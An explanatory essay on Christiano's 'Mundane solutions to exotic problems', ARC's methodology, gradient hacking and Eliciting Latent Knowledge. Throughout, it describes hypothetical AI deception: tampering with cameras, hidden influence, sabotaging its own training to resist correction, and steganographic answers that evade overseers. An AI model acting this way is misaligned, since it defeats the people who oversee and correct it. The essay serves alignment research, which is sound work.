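# Paul Christiano's "Mundane solutions to exotic problems" (2021) and how it held up

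## The post and the research method behind it

"Mundane solutions to exotic problems" is a May 2021 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. In it, Christiano addresses an apparent tension in his own work. He spends much of his time on exotic problems, which are failures that require unusual abilities in the model, such as manipulating its own training or making plans that unfold over generations. But he expects mundane solutions, which are simple, general training methods not specific to those failures, and he says his results should look "mundane and even boring". He tries to reconcile the two with a property he calls epistemic competitiveness, which an overseer has when its answers reflect everything the trained model knows. He argues that such an overseer will gain exotic abilities when the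 model does.

Christiano had just changed jobs when he wrote the post. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left at the end of January 2021, largely because he wanted to work on more theoretical questions. On 27 April, *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit of which he was then the only researcher. He told Filan in a podcast interview that he had gone from years of mostly writing code to working at whiteboards.

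### How a network learns

The argument uses some terms from machine learning. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, of which there may be billions. The network takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output, such as an answer. Training consists of scoring the outputs and adjusting the parameters so that later outputs score better. This means lowering a score that measures error, called a loss, or raising one that measures success, called a reward.

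Gradient descent is the standard way of making the adjustments. For each parameter, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that one number moved slightly. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. Every parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters together, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. Training repeats the step many times on different inputs.

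Christiano usually pictures a network that receives an input x, makes a somewhat random decision y, and earns a reward r(x, y). Training raises the average reward. This is a behavioural reward (or loss) because it depends only on what the network outputs on given inputs. Two networks that give the same outputs in training get the same reward, whatever computation produced those outputs. For example, a network that answers honestly can get the same reward as one that answers well only as long as that serves some other goal.

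### Proposing algorithms and breaking them

In his March 2021 post *My research methodology*, Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The term excludes ordinary errors and misunderstandings. In his research, he alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might avoid egregious misalignment and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm produces it anyway.

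Christiano starts from a benchmark, a training method that would yield a capable AI if nobody worried about safety. A proposed algorithm must come close to the benchmark in capability and cost, because he fears developers would not use a safe method that is much slower or weaker. He rejects an algorithm if there is even one plausible story in which it turns out egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.

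In the interview with Filan, he explained that such a story contains a few lines of pseudo-code for a program the network might have learned, a simple world in which this program scores well, and an assumption about gradient descent that fits what researchers know, for instance that it can find the simplest program reaching a given loss. He then designs a fix for that one case, and only later tries to merge his fixes into a single algorithm.

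A commenter on the methodology post put its logic into symbols. Christiano wants to establish a claim of the form

∃A ∀w Safe(A, w)

that is, there is an algorithm A that is safe in every plausible world w. Computer scientists attack claims of this shape by keeping a list of counterexamples. They find an A that handles everything on the list, search for a new w that breaks it, add that w to the list, and go round again. This already removes some of the tension in the May post. Christiano puts a far-fetched case on the list because it breaks a proposal, however unlikely the case may be, and one plain algorithm could still handle the whole list.

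The loop can end when Christiano has a precise algorithm and still can't find a failure story for it. The next step is then to implement the algorithm and see how it works. If every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible in the worst case, which he counts as a second kind of victory. He discards a story if it turns out to contradict something he knows about the world.

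### Four proposals and the stories against them

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote most of the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarised the method and began the sequence one step earlier than Christiano does, with a reward function that a programmer writes by hand. This can lead to a familiar failure called specification gaming, in which the system does what the reward function specifies but not what the programmer intended. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt could cover the lens.

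The natural fix is to have people judge the results. In the version that *My research methodology* describes, a model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would rate highly. This can fail if the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand. Some plans may then gain influence in ways that the model accounts for but a person watching can't see. The AI might change configuration files to open a security hole that no reviewer can recognise, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Once it controls the cameras, it can show people a fake outcome that looks better than any real one. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and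 for his purposes it only has to be possible.

Iterated amplification is meant to give the raters more help. People train AI assistants, use them to evaluate a somewhat stronger AI, and repeat, breaking each hard judgement into pieces that they and their assistants can handle. But some knowledge cannot be broken into pieces. Christiano remarked to Filan that a person cannot work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by decomposing the question; somebody has to go and look. Gradient descent extracts a great deal of such knowledge from its training data, through a process far larger than anything the finished AI can carry out or remember. The finished model might therefore predict what code is running on a computer that no camera shows, while its assistants cannot check the prediction. Developers who refuse to use these predictions fall behind, while those who use them face the problem of the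 hacked cameras again. Shah gives an example that is easier to picture, in which a model learns a language from a huge amount of text and seeks power only when it works in that language, which its overseers cannot understand.

Imitative generalization tries to get the knowledge out in a form that people can use. In Christiano's description to Filan, gradient descent searches for a reference manual to give to human beings. A good manual is one that looks plausible and also lets people who trust it predict the training data. Written as a formula, the search maximises

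log P(z) + log P(D | z)

where z is the manual, P(z) is how plausible it is in advance, and P(D | z) is how well people equipped with it predict the data D. Now imagine that the best predictive model describes the world in atoms and reads the data straight off the simulated computer that stores it. The manual must then contain the facts about atoms. It would also need a passage explaining which atoms make up a person, or a camera that somebody has tampered with. But that passage makes the manual longer and so lowers the first term, and it adds nothing to the second, because the atoms already predict the data. The search leaves out exactly the part that people needed.

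Christiano then found that this story was inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the same difficulty returns if the model uses concepts that are merely alien to people and simpler than theirs. One reader objected that people would surely notice that their manual contained nothing about the things they cared about, and could have the system search again. That would prevent the deception but leave them without a usable model, and an uncompetitive algorithm also fails Christiano's test. Christiano separately worried about competitiveness because a manual in ordinary text is a poor way to store what a billion parameters can hold, and is much harder to search over.

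The gap between an AI's concepts and a person's became the subject of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC is hiring!*, a notice for the group's early 2022 recruitment, recommended the report as probably the best illustration of how ARC worked. By then ARC had two research staff and still aimed to find strategies that would keep working however large the models grew and however they operated internally.

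### Why the worst case, and what odds he gave

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with size. Christiano wanted an algorithm that works however those details turn out. He acknowledged that this much stricter requirement might be impossible to meet, but he thought it made the research easier in some respects. Telling one story of how an algorithm fails is usually quicker than working out how it behaves in practice. Toy cases become useful, because an algorithm that works everywhere has to work in them. And an algorithm that works across a very wide range of imagined futures has a good chance of working in one nobody foresaw. A commenter doubted the first point, because accepting an algorithm requires ruling out every story of failure. Christiano replied that no algorithm was yet near that stage, so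 researchers would be doing the quicker work for a while.

Many people also object that the networks in his stories are unrealistic, because real ones do not simulate atoms or derive theorems from a tidy set of axioms. He agrees, but expects powerful models to contain steps that resemble these, and he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model's thinking is complicated. He thinks a scheme that fails on simple cognition will probably fail on messy cognition too. A scheme that works on simple cognition could still fail on messy cognition, in which case he would move on to harder stories.

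*My research methodology* puts the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment at 25–50%. Christiano thought the chance that AI turns out safe was higher, because improvised methods might well hold long enough for early AI systems to take over the alignment work. Even if such a strategy were found, experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had imagined.

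He described the support for the number as a "soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had looked much harder to him ten years before. In his experience, theoretical problems surprisingly often turn out to have either a solution or a clear explanation of why there is none. Modern machine learning uses simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well, so perhaps alignment can use such algorithms too. None of this is strong evidence, and he said it would be crazy to be confident based on it. He told Filan that others expected him to go in circles for years and then give up, and that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know whether to wind down the theory work.

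### The debate in the comments

The methodology post originally described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One commenter found this a bizarre way to describe the default result of optimising for almost anything. The commenter warned that a newcomer from an AI company would conclude that a giant model trained for high ratings was safe unless somebody added special code to make it dangerous. Christiano reworded the passage but kept his view. He compared the failure to a malicious file that, when unzipped, starts recording the user's keystrokes and sending them to a remote server. Careless software may well allow this, but it is so far from what anyone wants an unzipping program to do that good programmers should be able to rule it out entirely. He also argued that even if optimising for almost anything leads to catastrophe, people's actual attempts to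 build useful AI need not. Another commenter supported him by pointing out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet the bridges engineers build stand. The reply was that nobody could yet sketch a design for a safe AI.

This dispute affects the odds more than the method. Christiano can run his loop whether egregious misalignment is the default or rare. But his 25–50% estimate rests partly on his sense that the failure must be avoidable, and he conceded that his conclusion would change without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a reason to doubt that the failure is avoidable. As Christiano described their disagreement to Filan, Yudkowsky thinks intelligence may be inseparable from the goals it develops to serve. If so, nobody can extract what a dangerous system knows without also getting its intentions, and Christiano's approach depends on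 separating the two.

Shah liked the method but doubted that he could use it. He asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to send him back to designing algorithms. Christiano said his bar was low, and that he counts a story as plausible until something proves it implausible. Shah replied that he could then defeat any proposal with the same story, in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere except in that circumstance, and the circumstance arises. Christiano said that he starts from much the same place, but then asks what rule the model learned, why gradient descent would have found it, and why it leads the model to kill people. After a limited number of such questions, he either finds a contradiction or accepts the story. Christiano agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah said he could not yet reproduce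 the intuitions involved. The atom story shows that the questioning does catch mistakes, but the reliability of a verdict of "no plausible failure story" depends on the people who searched for one, and very few people were searching in 2021.

Christiano offered early cryptography as a precedent, because its founders also worked by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. Wei Dai said the comparison had made him far more pessimistic, since supposedly secure systems so often turn out to have holes, and asked why it had not done the same to Christiano. Christiano was not sure, but said that concrete cases of experts going wrong in subtle ways might change his mind. In his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a security proof does not cover, and the holes stay open mostly because people do not care enough to close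 them. He suggested SSH, the common protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. He guessed that somebody already knew of a material weakness in its security proof or, failing that, that an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort. He also doubted how far the comparison applies, since cryptographers have to defend against attackers who already exist, whereas alignment is more about not creating one. He did not expect a proof of safety. At best, he hoped for convincing arguments that survived some years of attempts to break them, followed by practical work orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work.

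## The argument: an overseer that knows whatever the model knows

The argument in the May 2021 post depends on epistemic competitiveness, which Christiano never defines precisely there. He asks readers to assume a question-answerer that has this property throughout training. One reader complained about the missing definition and guessed that the term meant ascription universality, a property Christiano had tried to formalise in 2019. That 2019 definition is the closest thing the argument has to a precise basis. Christiano told Shah in the comments that he expected to revisit the argument with a clearer sense of what the term meant.

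### What it means to know everything another system knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano compares a question-answering system A with some other computation C, such as a neural network. He finds out what A believes by asking it. C may not use language or may hide things, so he allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from what it does. For example, an observer can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move what it must believe about the position. Similarly, if a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, then it in some sense knows that 113,327 is prime. But the knowledge must come from the program, not from the method used to infer its beliefs. A program that answers "yes" to everything does not know Fermat's Last Theorem. Christiano has no precise test for "reasonable" and calls this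 the biggest source of informality in the definition.

He then has to say when A is better informed than C. Greater accuracy about every single quantity is too much to ask, because even learning a true fact will push some estimates in the wrong direction. So he brings in a third party and asks whom she would trust. A's beliefs dominate C's, from her point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every simple property Φ

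E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E₁[X] is A's estimate of X, E₂[X] is the estimate an observer infers from C, and E is the third party's own expectation. Φ is any simple piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given". Whatever such information the third party learns, her best guess at X is the estimate she expects A to give.

Suppose X is the share of patients who will recover on a new drug. The third party learns that A's estimate is about 0.7 and C's is about 0.4. If A dominates C, her estimate is then 0.7. If it is 0.6 instead, she has learned something from C's estimate that A has not taken into account, so A does not know everything C knows.

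No fixed A can dominate every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than A. Christiano therefore lets A become more powerful as C does. He calls a family of answerers ascription universal if the answerer built for C dominates C, for every C and every reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs. Ideally the answerer is only slightly more powerful than C, and it may use C as a hint, for instance by sharing a network's weights and internal activity throughout training. The 2021 argument needs this practical version.

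The condition requires someone to trust A, which is weaker than requiring A to be right, and Christiano accepts this. If C makes a plan to trick A, someone who trusts A in this way does not expect the plan to work, so they no longer have the worry that motivated the research, even though something bad may still happen. But the result depends on who is judging, and Shah pointed out that the definition does not exclude an answerer that wins trust with convincing but invalid arguments.

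### The four premises

With this property, the argument of the post has four premises:

1. An exotic failure needs an exotic capability, so the model knows whatever it is exploiting.
2. Developers can train an answerer that shares the model's knowledge throughout training.
3. Knowledge about oneself or the far future is the same in kind as other knowledge, so the answerer will have it too.
4. If the overseer asks the right question and acts on the answer, the failure does not occur.

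The post assumes the second premise, which became ARC's main research problem. Christiano uses two examples to show how the others work.

### Gradient hacking

In gradient hacking, a model acts to steer its own training towards an outcome it prefers. This could ruin training even if the reward function perfectly captured the quality of every output. Suppose a misaligned model has parameters θ₀ and predicts that training may move them to θ, on the way to a much better aligned model at θ*. The model can arrange to perform badly whenever its parameters are θ. The loss at θ is then high, so training moves back towards θ₀. The losses in this table are invented for illustration.

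| Parameters | What the model does there | Behavioural loss | Overseer's answer to "What should the loss be?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | Performs fairly well, with bad aims | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| θ | Performs badly on purpose | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| θ* | Performs well, with good aims | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on the behavioural loss stays at θ₀, because getting past θ would mean climbing from 0.30 to 0.80. (Real gradient descent follows local slopes and does not compare three separate points, but it can get stuck in the same way.) The overseer knows what the model knows, including why performance is so bad at θ and what lies beyond it. It therefore sets the loss at θ to 0.25, so the loss now falls from each point to the next. In the other two rows it has nothing to add, so it returns the behavioural loss. Christiano regards that loss as a very good heuristic that fails only when the model is reasoning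 about the loss itself.

Shah first took the proposal to mean that the overseer would assign a high loss to attempts at gradient hacking. Christiano corrected him, explaining that the overseer doesn't punish attempts and in this case gives a low loss to a model that is visibly misbehaving, because training needs to pass through that point. Shah asked why the overseer should not penalise the attempt as well. Christiano was less sure that an epistemically competitive overseer and a normal training loop would be enough for that. He was fairly comfortable only with the claim that if a model can use what it knows to make training work worse, the overseer can use the same knowledge to make training work better.

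The solution is mundane because its question, "What should the loss be?", doesn't mention gradient hacking. But to answer it, the overseer must know facts about the network and also judge which future parameters would be better. If it judges wrongly, it could reward bad behaviour for the sake of an improvement that never comes. Christiano wrote that it was not clear the scheme would work, and strongly guessed that the eventual algorithm would look quite different. He still thought it more likely than not that the core difficulty would be getting an answerer that knows what the model knows, as it already was in ordinary cases.

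### People without microscopes

The second example is about power that people cannot see. Christiano imagines people who have no microscopes and an AI with a working model of the microscopic world. Events there affect the people, but the effects look like noise to them, just as cancer seems to strike at random if nobody understands cells. The AI might do nothing obviously harmful for years while it builds up influence at the microscopic level, and that influence would eventually determine what happens to everyone.

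People who can judge a plan only by its visible results would have to look generations ahead, to when their descendants have the science to understand what happened. Predicting that far ahead seems far beyond a system trained on feedback that arrives within seconds. Christiano replies that the malicious AI has already generalised this far, because its plan relies on predicting what its hidden influence will do generations later. If the answerer generalises as well as the planner, people can ask it what their descendants will discover, and reject the plan. The training doesn't have to address long time spans specifically.

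Christiano adds that if the AI could not generalise this far, "we'd have no problem at all". This is too strong, since an AI could gather hidden influence because influence is usually useful, without forecasting how anyone will use it in two hundred years. Neither the planner nor the answerer would then know the distant outcome. A question about the present, such as whether the plan gives the AI power that people cannot observe, might still expose the hidden influence. So the fourth premise depends heavily on which question people think to ask.

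### Attempts to build a gradient hacker

Christiano thought gradient hacking would take "an incredible amount of introspective access and control". Later in 2021, members of EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to build an example by hand. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes their design, in which an honest part of a network does the task, a malicious part pursues another goal, and a third mechanism spoils the network's output unless the malicious part gets better at its goal. Gradient descent would then improve the malicious part because that would stop the spoiling.

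But gradient descent also changes the mechanism and the goal, and it can lower the loss more easily by switching off the mechanism or making the goal trivial. The builders therefore had to protect both from updates while still letting the mechanism pass gradients to the malicious part. Multiplying a component's output by zero protects the component but also stops it from affecting anything. A staircase-shaped function can pass values through with zero slope, but the builders could not see how a network would learn one and keep it stable.

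A commenter suggested keeping two copies of the malicious logic, so that changing either one alone would make no difference. The post's author replied with a short proof. Let h(f₁, f₂) be a smooth function that combines the outputs of the copies. To protect both copies while they agree, both of its partial derivatives must be zero wherever f₁ = f₂. Now define g(x) = h(x, x). Then

g′(x) = ∂h/∂f₁ + ∂h/∂f₂ = 0

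so g is constant, and two copies that agree cannot influence the result at all. The commenter answered that his idea did not need a dedicated combining function. The group ended with neither a working example nor a proof that none exists.

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, reaches a similar view after more failed attempts. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once according to its own effect on the loss, with no memory or foresight. A malicious subnetwork cannot get it to accept a higher loss now for a lower one later. Nor can the subnetwork prevent changes by attaching a penalty to them, because gradient descent "will blithely trigger the tripwire" and then remove the penalty. The author acknowledged that the failures might reflect a lack of creativity. The argument also covers only training on data that the model cannot influence.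 In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so its outputs help determine what it trains on next, which gives it another route to gradient hacking.

Researchers have since observed language models acting to influence their own training. This is much easier than controlling individual parameters, because a model only needs to understand that it is in training and roughly what earns reward. The capability turned out less exotic than Christiano expected, but his argument can still hold, because an overseer could know whatever the model knows when it chooses answers to influence its training.

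Shah's summary of Christiano's 2019 work includes a harder case for the first premise, in which a model has learned to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor at present. Before then, the model may have no plan to deceive anyone, and so no knowledge of such a plan for the overseer to share. Christiano suggested searching separately for situations in which the model would misbehave, using descriptions of inputs that nobody can yet produce.

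### How well models report their own states

The overseer can block gradient hacking only if the answerer has access to what the model knows about itself. Christiano saw no reason to treat this knowledge as special, since a model learns about itself and about the world for the same reason, which is that training rewards a low loss. He conceded that a solution might not cover introspection and that something more exotic might then be needed, but he doubted it.

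Much of the experimental work on this question follows *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to talk about a word and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial succeeded only if the model reported the injection and identified the concept, and did so before writing the word. Across 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Anthropic's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model said that "the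 ocean remains calm and undisturbed" but denied noticing anything.

A model that fails such a test may lack the information, or it may have it and not report it. Several results support the second explanation. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights are public. When they removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a single small vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), simply giving a model an accurate description of how it might detect an injection raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points.

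The gap is widest in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight fairly small public models and asked each whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, their answers were no better than guessing. The chance that a model rated an altered run higher than an unaltered one was 0.5007. Yet in two of the models, a simple classifier applied to the same internal activity detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model he fine-tuned to report this kind of change correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, although its training had not included those particular alterations.

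Other researchers doubt that successful reports show introspection in a strong sense. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect that something is odd without knowing what it is, and then guess common words such as "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four public models frequently mistook these prompts for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. This suggests that the models were detecting that something was unusual, not that someone had tampered with their internal states.

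Christiano only needs training to produce accurate reports, even if models don't volunteer them, and the results on training are more encouraging. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. On a 100-point scale of agreement with reference descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain itself scored 76. A different model of similar size scored 70, and a much larger Llama scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers connected it to the smaller one. Models closely related to the target did about as well as the target, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals.

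These results are compatible with the third premise, since ordinary fine-tuning was enough to get models to report hidden information. But the reports concern small facts, such as whether somebody altered a layer, and the researchers had the correct answers to train on. Nobody could provide correct answers for some of what a gradient hacker would know about its future training.

### Whether the countermeasures arrive in time

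Christiano wrote that exotic countermeasures would appear "just in time to avoid exotic failures". In a written discussion on 11 December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture described how they might come too late. In his scenario, people and a supervising AI can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and a planning AI learns not to propose bad plans of that length. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead. It proposes a plan with terrible long-term effects, and the supervisors approve it because they cannot predict effects that far ahead.

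Christiano replied that the "magic" was in the step where the planner improves, and asked what mechanism would give the planner this ability without also giving it to the supervisor. In his simple version of the scheme, planner and supervisor are two outputs of a single network and learn from the same experience. If the planner uses a calculator, both receive the result. Alfour had pictured developers fine-tuning the supervisor on top of the planner, which could leave the supervisor a step behind. He suggested that a planner might try ten teaching methods from the internet and find that only the tenth works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from those ten trials too.

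Christiano did expect behaviour to change suddenly. An AI might cooperate until it was capable enough to incapacitate its overseer, without any failed attempts first. But the knowledge behind that change need not appear suddenly, and an overseer that knew what the AI knew could warn people beforehand.

Alfour's stronger objection was that the thinking may happen outside the network. A model that keeps notes, uses tools and interacts with its surroundings becomes part of a larger system, and what the network believes matters less and less. Christiano agreed that even a network with pencil and paper could in principle end up "deliberately and creatively disempowering everyone" without representing this internally. This is an exception to the first premise, because an answerer that shares the network's knowledge would not know about the danger either.

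Christiano doubted that the exception would matter soon. The models of the time stored long-term information mostly as text, which people could supervise directly. He also argued that if the network were aligned, it would try to keep the larger system aligned, much as people before writing might have wondered how writing would change their values. He expected machine learning to speed up both the problem and the work on solving it. To show that the problem would outpace the solutions, he said, Alfour had to explain why AI systems would change in ways they were trying to avoid without getting better at preventing those changes. Alfour agreed that he needed this step and had been about to argue for it, but time ran short and they left the question unresolved.

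Christiano's answer to the original scenario also requires the supervisor to report what the planner knows. He told Alfour that gradient descent could always produce a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, and would produce a different one only if it achieved a lower loss. A supervisor that tells people what they already believe might achieve a lower loss.

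## Whether a model can be trained to say what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's first technical report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined the risk that a question-answerer tells people what they already believe even when the model knows better. The problem, which they named ELK, is how to train a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer.

ELK requires less than epistemic competitiveness. The model only has to answer plain questions about the world, and it fails only if it gives an answer it clearly knows is wrong. The overseer in the May 2021 post must answer the harder question of what the loss should be. Christiano and his co-authors thought plain facts might still be enough, because people could use them to score possible futures, for instance by checking that everyone is safe and still able to make later decisions for themselves.

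### The SmartVault

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI does it. As in Christiano's earlier story of the hacked cameras, a part of the AI called the predictor forecasts the video that would follow from an action, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others might let a thief replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the video after a swap must have taken the swap into account, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

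ARC therefore adds a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's computations about what is happening. The simplest way to train it is on scenes that people fully understand. In these scenes, a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people supply the answers. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

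To see how this could fail, ARC assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, webs of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is. A direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports its location in human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

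Suppose the reporter trains on 1,000 questions that people can check. The loss is

L = (1/1000) Σ ℓ(aᵢ, hᵢ)

where aᵢ is the reporter's answer to question i, hᵢ is the answer people gave, and ℓ is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. The diamond's true location appears nowhere in the formula. After training, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place.

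| Reporter | Loss if people answer all 1,000 correctly | Loss if people get one wrong | Answer to "Is the diamond there?" after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 0.001 | No |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only where people are wrong. If every training answer is correct, both get the same loss. If even one contains a human mistake, the simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake. Which reporter gradient descent would find depends on other things, such as which is simpler or faster to compute, and ARC designed most of its proposed fixes to exploit these differences.

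### Repairs and what breaks them

Better training data is the obvious place to start, but it may not rule out every reporter that imitates human judgment. A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers consider numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the question wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter could learn to check all 100 weaknesses, as an unusually thorough person would. It would score perfectly in training and still miss an attack that relies on an undiscovered property of transistors.

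AI assistants could teach people more physics, but this approach has the same problem as iterated amplification. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

Another repair is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs a way to look up each human concept in the predictor. The penalty favours the translator as long as the predictor is fairly small. But the human model stays the same size as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to diamonds, and at some point that is more complicated than simulating a person.

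A subtler penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates that a thief took the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on the later steps is suspect. ARC's counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe before it calculates whether the theft will happen. A reporter that relies on whichever result comes first will report that the diamond is safe.

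### The contest and the forecast

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every known counterexample, even if ARC could then think of a new one. ARC told entrants it suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem, and that the loss would need a term that depends on the model's internal structure. If so, a loss based only on behaviour isn't enough to produce the overseer that Christiano's argument assumes, though a loss with such a term could still be simple and general.

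The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* list 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000 in awards. Most submissions explored ideas that the center had already considered.

Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If the same video could result from either a safe diamond or a hacked camera, the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different ones. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers would vary without revealing what had happened.

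A popular refinement rewards the reporter if its answers help a second AI, usually by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers are much less useful. But the reporter could hide information in innocent-looking answers (steganography), for instance through its choice of words. Entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers. ARC replied that the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that the video does not settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently. It considered that a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

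A counterexample must be a consistent, physically possible case in which training could produce a reporter that gives clearly wrong answers despite knowing better. Such a case shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that a real predictor would work as the case assumes or that gradient descent would find the bad reporter in practice. ARC acknowledged in the contest rules that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Some counterexamples are also weaker than others. For example, Christiano and his co-authors could not rule out a clever dataset on which a penalty for slow computation would favour the direct translator.

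In its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC was optimistic that it would make "significant progress" by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to a solution or by understanding why the problem is difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's whole picture at 25%. At the end of the year, ARC had more proposals and sharper counterexamples, but it could still break every strategy it had. It had also started on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual reasons behind a model's output and does not need a trained reporter. One later review of ARC's announcement called ELK "still an open problem". The contest had improved people's understanding of particular difficulties, but ARC's forecast had not clearly come true.

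### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that ELK does not address the hardest part of alignment. He wrote his criticism as a dialogue with an imaginary version of the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the plan. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

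Soares thinks the new abilities might not come from gradient descent. People's technological knowledge grew mainly through culture, with little change in their genes, and an AI might improve in a similar way. Developers could then find it hard to remove bad behaviour through further training. He also expects the AI's concepts to become unreadable just when people most need to read them. He imagines somebody who scans mammals' brains throughout evolution, learns to decode the visual cortex, and then meets an animal that thinks about topology. If the reporter did keep up with the AI, it would have gone through the same sudden change, and Soares asks what would keep it honest.

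ARC had already taken on the problem of unreadable concepts, since its counterexamples allow the predictor's concepts to differ from people's by any amount, though Soares gives reasons to expect ARC to fail at this. His point about gradient descent is more damaging, because ARC's version of ELK assumes that gradient descent produced the knowledge. Alfour's objection that the important thinking may happen outside the network challenges the same assumption.

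### Training models to admit misbehaviour

The ELK report suggested that its simplest strategy might work in practice, and later experiments on language models resemble that strategy. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an earlier method called self-report fine-tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden bad objectives in adversarial tests. ELK needs this kind of generalisation, from questions trainers can check to facts a model would otherwise conceal.

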